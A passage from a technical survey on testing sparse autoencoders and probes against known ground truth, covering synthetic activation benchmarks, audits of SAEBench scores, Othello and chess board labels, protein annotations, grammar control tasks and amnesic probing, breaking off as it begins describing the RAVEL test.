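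In a real network, nobody can check whether the sparsest explanation is the true one. Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes an early test on generated data, where the true features are known. The researchers drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, made each activation by summing a few of them, and trained an SAE on these activations. It recovered nearly all the directions, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly. The same method gave noticeably different results on a small language model, so the researchers did not conclude that they had found its true features.

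Korznikov and colleagues made the test harder, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, the same as the number of features. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance. (JumpReLU SAEs keep a latent at zero until it passes a learned threshold.) A feature counted as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 features, although they were recoverable, since a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them.

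When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The rarest features were active only about three times in a million samples, so some of these misses are excusable, but the misses in the easier setting are not. Reconstruction error would not have revealed the misses in either setting.

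### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

Earlier synthetic tests differed from study to study, and many had fewer than ten features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proposed a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature's direction is a random unit vector, and its cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a language model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much.

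Real concepts depend on one another, so the benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The roles resemble "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", although the synthetic features have no such meanings. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. To produce one activation vector, the generator works as follows:

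1. It draws a random number for every feature, with weak correlations between features, and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold. Common features have low thresholds. The target rates fall from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
2. It switches off any feature whose parent is off. If several siblings are on, it keeps one at random, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
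3. It gives every remaining feature a strength, drawn from a bell curve with a mean between 4 and 5, and scales a child's strength with its parent's.
4. It adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by strength.

Step 2 would make children too rare, so the generator raises their chances in step 1 to compensate. A child that should be on in 5% of samples, with a parent that is on in 20%, starts with a chance of about 25%, plus a correction for competition with its siblings. If the rows of $D$ are the feature directions, $\mathbf{c}$ holds the strengths (mostly zeros, with about 34 features on at a time) and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset, the result is

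$$\mathbf{x} = D^{\top}\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{b}$$

An SAE in this test normally has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. At best, the SAE in this test can find the 4,096 most common features.

### Matching directions and matching firings

The benchmark has two main measures of quality. GT-MCC, the ground-truth mean correlation coefficient, compares directions. It pairs each latent $j$ with a different true feature $\pi(j)$, chosen so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and averages the similarities. If $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, and there are $L$ latents,

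$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big|\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{d}_{\pi(j)}\big|$$

A perfect dictionary scores 1, but a random one would still score roughly 0.15 because, with 16,384 features to choose from, at least one will be slightly aligned with almost any direction.

GT-F1 matches each latent with the true feature it most resembles and computes the F1 score between the samples where the latent is on and the samples where the feature is on. GT-F1 can disagree with GT-MCC. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction, and its feature is on in 100 of 10,000 samples. If the latent is on in those 100 samples and in 100 others, its F1 is 0.67, but it contributes 1 to GT-MCC.

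Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of five designs, with an average of 15 to 45 latents active per sample. Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed nearly the same. The best Matryoshka SAE reached a GT-F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained on the true firings averaged 0.97. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall and lowered precision.

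The narrow dictionary accounts for some of this, since an SAE with too few latents can lower its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one. But Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had a latent for every feature, and three of the four designs still failed. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separated an SAE's two tasks, learning a dictionary and deciding which latents are on. A standard sparse-inference algorithm recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but did no better than the SAE's own encoder when given the dictionary the SAE had learned. This suggests that the learned directions are the main problem.

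### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

The most surprising result in SynthSAEBench is that matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five designs but did poorly on both GT-MCC and GT-F1. These SAEs select latents one at a time. At each step they take the latent whose direction best fits what is left of the activation vector, then subtract its contribution.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features the same, which makes the features overlap more. Reconstruction got worse for the other designs, as expected, but improved for matching pursuit, while GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. Apparently the matching pursuit SAEs were using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

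The pentagon shows how this can happen. If features 1 and 3 are on, matching pursuit picks the direction of feature 2 because it fits best. That single latent reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it represents a feature that is off. A crowded space has many such coincidences, and a procedure that searches harder for a good fit will find more of them.

Most of the ranking held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, firing rates and depth of the trees. But when feature strengths varied very widely, a plain SAE with an L1 penalty, otherwise one of the weaker designs, had the best GT-MCC. Nobody knows how widely strengths vary in a language model, so we can't tell from the benchmark which design is best for one.

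### Three scores from SAEBench

Researchers usually compare SAEs for language models with SAEBench, a suite of tests that doesn't require a list of true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check whether the suite's scores rise with the quality they are supposed to measure. Three of the scores can be computed on synthetic data.

*Sparse probing* starts from a labelled property, such as whether a text is in French. It finds the few latents most informative about the label, trains a probe on only those, and measures the probe's accuracy. High accuracy with one latent suggests that the SAE has concentrated the property in that latent.

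*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) tests whether related concepts have separate latents. For example, it trains one probe for each of four professions, finds the latents whose removal most damages the "nurse" probe, and sets them to zero. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for "nurse" and by an average of 5 for the other three professions, the score is the difference, 0.15.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased probe. In its training texts, for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so the probe can use gender to predict profession. SCR then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. If the biased probe is right 60% of the time on balanced texts and a probe trained on balanced texts is right 90% of the time, raising the biased probe's accuracy to 75% closes half the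 gap and gives a score of 0.5.

Chanin's synthetic versions use whether a feature fires as the label. A probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is on, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both on. TPP uses four sibling features from a tree in place of professions, and SCR uses two features from different trees. Some tasks involve only features outside the 4,096 most common. An SAE with 4,096 latents should have none for those features, so these tasks serve as a negative control.

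### How the scores did against the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs, seven for each of five designs, and added four controls. Two had random weights, one of them adjusted so that the right number of latents was on. The third was a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among its latents. The fourth was a perfect SAE, with 4,096 true directions and the exact firings. The table gives each score's rank correlation with the two measures of quality across the 35 trained SAEs. For probing, the score covers only tasks about single common features.

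| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 (usual setting) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 (usual setting) | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin counts a score as valid if it tracks either GT-F1 or GT-MCC. This is lenient but reasonable, because the two measures often disagree. In four of the five designs, GT-F1 fell as more latents were active, while GT-MCC stayed level or rose.

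Sparse probing did best. Its scores track GT-MCC more closely than GT-F1 because the probe can set its own threshold, so a latent that is on too often doesn't lower the score. But it leaves little room to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, accuracy on single common features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sixteen imperfect latents are evidently enough to detect whether a feature is on. Scores on tasks that combined two or three features had a correlation of +0.87 with GT-MCC, perhaps because these tasks are harder and spread the SAEs' scores out more.

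TPP at its usual setting was unrelated to GT-MCC. Oddly, it correlated better (+0.42) on the control tasks about features the SAEs should not have learned. On this data, TPP does not mainly measure how well an SAE has found the common features.

SCR gave the perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones, although it looks acceptable in the table at its usual setting. This is possibly because the test removes ten latents regardless of how many the unwanted feature occupies. In a perfect dictionary, each feature occupies one latent, so removing the other nine can only do harm. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative when the test removes 500 latents. Optimizing an SAE for SCR might therefore move it away from the true features.

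### Checks on real SAEs

Chanin also tested the scores on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features but some failures are visible. In one check, Chanin deliberately broke a trained SAE in the same ways as the controls. This check included automated labelling and RAVEL, two scores that have no synthetic version. In automated labelling, a language model describes a latent, and the score measures how well the description predicts when the latent is on. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others.

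| | Sparse probing, 5 latents | TPP | SCR | Automated labelling | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.858 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling gives each latent another latent's direction, so the dictionary no longer describes the network. Sparse probing and automated labelling didn't detect this because they use only the latents' firings. Sparse probing must therefore correlate with GT-MCC indirectly, probably because SAEs that fire at the right times also tend to have learned good directions. TPP and SCR detected both kinds of damage, despite their faults on synthetic data.

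To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. For sparse probing with one latent, two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.035 for a single run of each to separate them with 95% confidence. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five reduced this to 0.004. TPP at its usual setting would require a difference of about 0.04, which is larger than its average score of 0.025.

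Another check tracked the scores of four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Sparse probing, automated labelling and RAVEL's main score rose for all four. TPP rose when it removed ten latents and fell when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its usual setting. Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign that the metric is flawed. That assumes SAEs improve as they train, which is likely but not certain. The synthetic results are also evidence against SCR, and they don't depend on this assumption.

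The SAEs in that check differed a lot from one another, but researchers often compare small variations of one design. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise. Four of these measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use. The other three were the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one latent, the same version with five latents, and RAVEL's main score. Under SCR and TPP at their usual settings, each seed produced a different best variant. A score that was pure noise would give this result about 38% of the time, so it illustrates the problem more than it proves it.

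### Would other synthetic data give the same verdict?

SynthSAEBench's firing rates and strengths are guesses at those in language models, so Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the generator. The table again shows rank correlations with GT-MCC among trained SAEs, using 16 latents for sparse probing and ten for SCR.

| Synthetic data | Sparse probing | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.49 | +0.65 |
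| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features are on half as often | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Features are on 1.5 times as often | +1.00 | −0.10 |

SCR went from almost perfect agreement with the truth to none. Chanin argues that noise in the choice of tasks can't explain such a swing, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. With five SAEs, moving one from first place to last changes a rank correlation from +1 to 0. Sparse probing's range in the table is also 1.00, as wide as SCR's. Chanin attributes sparse probing's zero to an irregular relation between GT-MCC and the number of active latents in that variant, but a similar irregularity might explain SCR's −0.10.

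The comparison is somewhat firmer with the four controls added. Sparse probing's correlation then stays between +0.58 and +1.00, while SCR's ranges from +0.13 to +0.64. Sparse probing seems the safer score, but its negative control also depends on the data. In two of the variants, its correlation on features the SAEs should not have learned rose from +0.23 to about +0.7. Any conclusion about a score therefore applies only to particular firing rates and strengths, and no one can yet measure which ones a language model has.

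The synthetic tests could not include automated labelling or RAVEL. Synthetic features are numbered directions with no meaning to describe, and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers it can change. The audit's only evidence for these two metrics is that their scores are fairly steady, rise during training and drop for at least some broken SAEs, all of which could also be true of a metric that favours the wrong features.

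Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench results carry over to language models because the benchmark reproduces patterns researchers had already seen there. For example, Matryoshka SAEs score well despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs score poorly despite good reconstruction. This argument is partly circular, because several of those patterns come from SAEBench, the suite that the audit then used synthetic data to judge. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso more cautiously describe the benchmark as a lower bound. Every feature in it is a straight direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is very unlikely to work on a real network. Success there is weaker evidence that a design will work on a real network, because some real features may not be single directions.

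*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes BeFOND, a new method without an encoder. It chooses which latents are on over many small steps, during which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. Like matching pursuit, it searches for an explanation of each input, but it had the highest GT-MCC of all the methods tested at every level of superposition, so a more elaborate search doesn't necessarily lead to the wrong features.

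Vafaii and colleagues then trained BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 latents, it reached an accuracy of 0.789 on the 113-dataset version of sparse probing when the probe used one latent, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE. The gap is small but well above the 0.004 that Chanin's noise test requires. On RAVEL, BeFOND scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for the best conventional SAE with the same amount of training. That SAE was a BatchTopK, although the Matryoshka design leads the conventional SAEs on synthetic data. BeFOND did best on both synthetic data and the language model, but the order of the designs below it depended on which score was used.

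## Games, proteins and grammar as labelled domains for sequence models

Synthetic activations come with a complete list of features, but no trained network produced them. Some trained networks process sequences in which a person or a program can label every position. The labels can record the pieces on the board after each move of a game, the function of each amino acid in a protein, or the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Like segmentation masks, these labels are input ground truth. Labels for board games are exact, those for proteins have gaps, and those for grammar depend on a linguistic theory.

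### Boards that follow from the moves

A chess transcript such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" lists the moves but not the board. The rules determine the board after every move, so a short program can label it without error. Karvonen and colleagues used such labels to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two transformers with the same design, eight layers and 512 dimensions. One was trained on 16 million human chess games, the other on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

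Each label is a yes-or-no property of the board state, such as "there is a knight on F3". Chess has 768 of these (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128. The researchers also added strategic properties for chess, such as pins.

*Coverage* takes the best F1 that any latent $i$ reaches for each property $g$ in the list $\mathcal{G}$, at any of the ten thresholds $t$, and averages over properties:

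$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g)$$

*Board reconstruction* allows several latents to share a property. The researchers use 1,000 games to find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for the property. They then predict the property in 1,000 other games whenever any of those latents is active, and compare the predicted board with the real one.

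Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 positions have a white knight on F3, and that an SAE has three relevant latents:

| Latent | Positions where it is on | Of these, with the knight | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 960 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| B | 900 | 870 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| C | 2,600 | 1,900 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Coverage records 0.83, from latent C. Reconstruction discards C as too imprecise and uses A and B. If these are never on together, they predict a knight in 1,900 positions and are right in 1,830, which gives an F1 of 0.94. Perhaps A responds to the knight when the king has castled and B when it hasn't. (The published score computes F1 for each board across all its pieces, not for each property.)

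These are the best results for each method:

| | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs capture most of the board, but they usually don't have a single latent for each piece on each square. The probes do better, as expected, because they train on the labels. SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096 on both scores, although the two sizes did not differ on the usual measures of reconstruction error and sparsity. Part of the gain in coverage may be due to chance, since Klotz and colleagues' untrained SAEs also scored higher with larger dictionaries.

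### How much of the board is just the list of moves

A network with random weights is a fairly weak baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) sets a stricter one for Othello, using a predictor that has no access to the network. It knows who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never works out which discs later changed colour. It still labels 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, compared with 46% by chance. Garg subtracts this floor from a probe's accuracy $A$ and divides by the room above it:

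$$U = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{1 - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

A linear probe for black, white and empty squares had an accuracy of 0.74 ($U = -0.30$), worse than the predictor that ignores colour changes. When Garg relabelled the same squares as "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 0.986, closing 92% of the gap between a floor of 0.81 and perfect accuracy.

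Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had discovered this relative encoding in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). A direction for "mine" stands for black on one move and white on the next, so no fixed direction stands for black. Colour labels and relative labels both describe the board perfectly, but only the relative labels match how the network stores it. A low score may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong set of labels, even if every label is correct. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by using only activations from just before white's move, when "mine" always means white.

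Garg's floor also helps to interpret the SAE results. The predictor without colour changes is right on only 65% of occupied squares. The best SAE scored an F1 of 0.95 for Othello on board reconstruction, which also ignores empty squares. Accuracy and F1 aren't quite the same measure, but the gap is large enough that the latents almost certainly track colour changes as well as placements.

### Editing the board inside the network

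A network could represent the board without using it to choose moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the Othello network. They edited the network's activations to change the board they represent, while keeping the list of moves given to the network the same. Othello's rules make this test unusually precise. Suppose the player to move has a disc on c4, the opponent has one on d4, and e4 is empty. Playing e4 is legal because it traps the disc on d4. If an experimenter edits the activations so that d4 belongs to the player, the network should stop predicting e4, unless e4 traps discs along another line.

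The edits worked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the result: the network predicted moves that were legal for the edited board, not the actual one. The original probes were nonlinear, which left some doubt about whether the network or the probe had computed the board. Nanda and colleagues reduced that doubt by getting the same control with simple vector addition. If $\mathbf{w}_{i,c}$ is the probe's direction for square $i$ in state $c$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit, the activations $\mathbf{h}$ become

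$$\mathbf{h} + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}_{i,c}$$

Editing the board at one layer may fail even if the network uses the board. Li and colleagues had to edit several layers, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) attributes this to the network building the board gradually, with several layers both adding to it and using it. In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained networks on more than one variant of the game and used the probe for one variant to edit boards in another. This worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. Cosine similarity, which several SAE scores rely on, can therefore understate how interchangeable two directions are.

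The interventions show that the network uses a representation of the board, but they don't show that it has learned the rules correctly. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello network trained on championship games. That network could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games.

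The edits also used probe directions, not the latents that Karvonen and colleagues scored. A latent with an F1 of 0.9 for "knight on F3" might have little effect on the predicted moves, and neither coverage nor board reconstruction measures that effect.

Researchers can use the rules to label anything computable from a game, so they can also look for more than pieces. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees over the board state to describe neurons, so a neuron can match a combination of squares. Cao and colleagues labelled illegal moves and detected them without supervision by measuring how far the activations moved between turns. The detector's AUC was about 0.68 on the activations and about 0.75 on the latents of the best of eight SAE designs. This suggests that an SAE can make some information easier to extract, but Cao and colleagues leave the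 question of causes to later work.

### Matching latents to protein annotations

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues. Protein language models learn from these chains much as text models learn from sentences. ESM-2, for example, learned to fill in hidden residues. The labels come from databases such as Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of a large public collection. Swiss-Prot records which residues form a binding site, a structural motif or a domain (a section of the chain with its own structure and often its own function).

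Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of a small ESM-2 model and compared the latents with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. Ordinary recall caused difficulties. One latent fires on two fixed positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set and nowhere else, so its precision is 1. The domains are hundreds of residues long, however, and its recall is only 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count precision by residue and recall by domain:

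$$P = \frac{\text{active residues inside the annotation}}{\text{active residues}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{domains with at least one such residue}}{\text{all domains}}$$

The latent's recall and F1 both rise to 1. This is reasonable for a detector that recognizes a domain from a small part of it, but a perfect score doesn't mean that the latent marks the whole domain. Here it marks only two positions, far fewer than the name "tyrosine recombinase domain" suggests.

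A latent counted as matched if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Up to 2,548 latents per layer passed, covering 143 concepts, compared with up to 46 neurons covering 15 concepts. Simon and Zou consider this strong evidence that ESM-2 stores concepts in superposition. The number of matches exaggerates the difference, because each layer has 32 times as many latents as neurons. At best, about 25% of latents and 14% of neurons matched a concept. The increase from 15 to 143 concepts is more convincing, especially given their control. When they shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs of the same size, hundreds of latents matched single types of amino acid, but none matched a biological concept.

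Newer work also shows why the number of matched latents is a poor summary. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model adapted to predict how proteins fold. Under the paper's labelling rule, 13.7% of the model's latents matched a concept, compared with 1.1% in an untrained dictionary. ESM-C, the protein model that supplies RumiFold's input, had more matched latents in total, most of which detected protein families. But only 7 of 69 kinds of active site had their own latent in ESM-C, compared with 19 in RumiFold.

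### Noise, unknown biology or a gap in the database

Across layers, Simon and Zou could label fewer than 20% of their latents with Swiss-Prot concepts. An unlabelled latent may be noise, or it may track either biology that nobody has described or something known that the database doesn't record. Simon and Zou had different evidence for each possibility.

To find gaps in the database, they examined proteins where a latent that closely matched a label fired although the label was missing. One latent marks a single position in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and InterPro, another database, listed a Nudix motif for the exception. InterPro also confirmed a missing label for a second latent. This is good evidence that some apparent errors are correct detections, although InterPro confirmed only that the motif or domain was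 somewhere in the protein. A third latent suggested new binding sites, but these had no such confirmation.

To separate noise from meaningful patterns, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 latents from example proteins and then predict how strongly each latent would fire on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. How well a description predicted activity was almost unrelated to how well the latent matched Swiss-Prot annotations (a correlation of 0.11), so many unlabelled latents seem to follow a pattern that a language model can describe. But they left out latents that fired strongly on too few proteins, and Claude predicted only the peak value for each protein, not where in the chain it would occur. The test can show that a latent is probably not noise, but establishing a new biological function would take a laboratory experiment.

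Other attempts show how easily an unlabelled latent can look meaningful. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied networks trained on gene activity in single cells, where 41% to 55% of latents had no annotation. Of these, 95% to 98.5% belonged to groups of latents that fired together and included annotated ones. However, 6 to 12 groups contained nearly all the latents, so almost any latent would have shared a group with an annotated one, as the paper acknowledges.

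*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) draws on another project, in which GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all 16,384 latents of an SAE. This leaves no latent unlabelled, but it doesn't solve the problem, because noisy latents get descriptions too. A description may also fail on new data. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding viral DNA in bacterial genomes, tested a latent of the genome model Evo 2 that the model's developers had associated with such DNA. The latent fired cleanly on viral regions in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others.

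There is less evidence that protein models use these latents than there is for Othello. Simon and Zou tested three latents that fire on every third residue in collagen-like chains, where the amino acid glycine repeats at that interval. When they raised these latents' activations at one glycine, the model's predicted probability of glycine also rose at a hidden position three places later. Raising latents that respond to any glycine affected only the position where they were raised. This supports the description "repeating glycine" for the three latents, but a repeating amino acid is a much simpler concept than a binding site, and Simon and Zou chose it because success was easy to measure.

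### Control tasks for grammar

Treebanks are large collections of sentences in which linguists have labelled the part of speech of every word and the grammatical relations between words. In the late 2010s, researchers trained many probes on these labels. The probes' high accuracy suggested that language models represent grammar, but a flexible probe might instead memorize each word's usual part of speech.

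Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Run" might count as a preposition in every sentence, whether it is really a noun or a verb. A probe can learn this task only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

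Several probes trained on ELMo, a language model, used part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank. An MLP probe is a small neural network.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP can memorize nearly any assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer.

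High accuracy on random tags also depends on the activations, however, because they have to identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection. Its probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the representation lacks grammar.

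Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes adapted to test for a different shortcut, though each task rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original version to part-of-speech tags. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to identify hidden states that help a model reach an answer when copied into another run. Early states in a chain of reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a state's position. One control tests for this by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

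### Removing grammatical information

Even a perfectly selective probe wouldn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by erasing a property from the final layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context:

1. They train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. They remove the directions the probe relies on. If $W$ holds the probe's weights, they multiply the activations by a projection matrix $P$ with $WP = 0$.
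3. They repeat both steps until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label.
4. They let BERT predict words from what remains.

As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
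|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Parts of speech clearly matter, since removing them hurts much more than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about dependency relations, but the evidence for it is weaker. Removing those relations meant removing 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and word prediction collapses even when that many random directions are removed.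 When the researchers supplied the correct relations again and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered to only 74%, so the procedure had removed other information too.

The phrase result comes from an experiment in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and copying that word hardly requires information about phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to predict a hidden word. Earlier layers may use them too, and the method removes only information that a linear probe can find. Even with these limits, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal across the six properties, although six is a small number.

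### What each domain can offer a language-model researcher

| | Board games | Proteins | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | The rules of the game | Database curators | Linguists |
| Completeness | Every square after every move, but only selected strategic properties | Many functions and sites unlabelled | Every word, within one grammatical scheme |
| Evidence that the network uses the labelled property | Strong for the board: edits change the predicted moves as the rules require | Limited: steering of a few simple latents | Mixed: strong for parts of speech, weak for phrase boundaries |
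| Closeness to ordinary language | Low | Low | It is ordinary language |

Board games provide the best combination of labels and interventions, but good performance there may not carry over to text. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested its new design on the two board-game scores. The results didn't clearly separate it from older designs, and it did somewhat worse when many latents were active. Yet Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores in SynthSAEBench. The Matryoshka paper notes that the chess network has only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents make up a large fraction of its capacity. Its main analysis uses the language model Gemma-2-2B.

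Grammar avoids the problem of transfer, but a treebank labels only a small part of what a language model needs to predict text. It doesn't record whether a statement is true, what a character in a story wants or which city a paragraph is about, so a test against a treebank would miss a network's representations of these. To bring games and language closer together, Li and colleagues proposed using grammar-engineering tools to generate sentences from a known state of the world. The labels would then be as exact as those for Othello, and the input would at least consist of words.

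## Evidence from large language models

A treebank labels the grammar of every word, but no dataset labels everything a language model might represent while processing ordinary text, so researchers label narrower things. They collect facts about named entities, such as the country a city is in, or give each text a single label, such as "in French". For template sentences, they can compute the variables that determine the correct next word. These labels are all input ground truth, because they describe the text or the world rather than the network. Some researchers also train a behaviour into a model and test whether an auditor can find it. This provides partial model ground truth, because they know the behaviour but not how the model produces it.

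### Moving Paris to Japan

A model that completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" must have information about the country somewhere in its activations. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an interpretability method can find that information and change it without changing anything else. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It includes 3,552 cities, each with six attributes, including country, language and continent. The tests generally use only prompts that the model answers correctly.

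Suppose a method proposes that some feature, such as a group of latents or directions, holds a city's country. The test goes as follows:

1. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and records the feature's value at the last token of the city's name.
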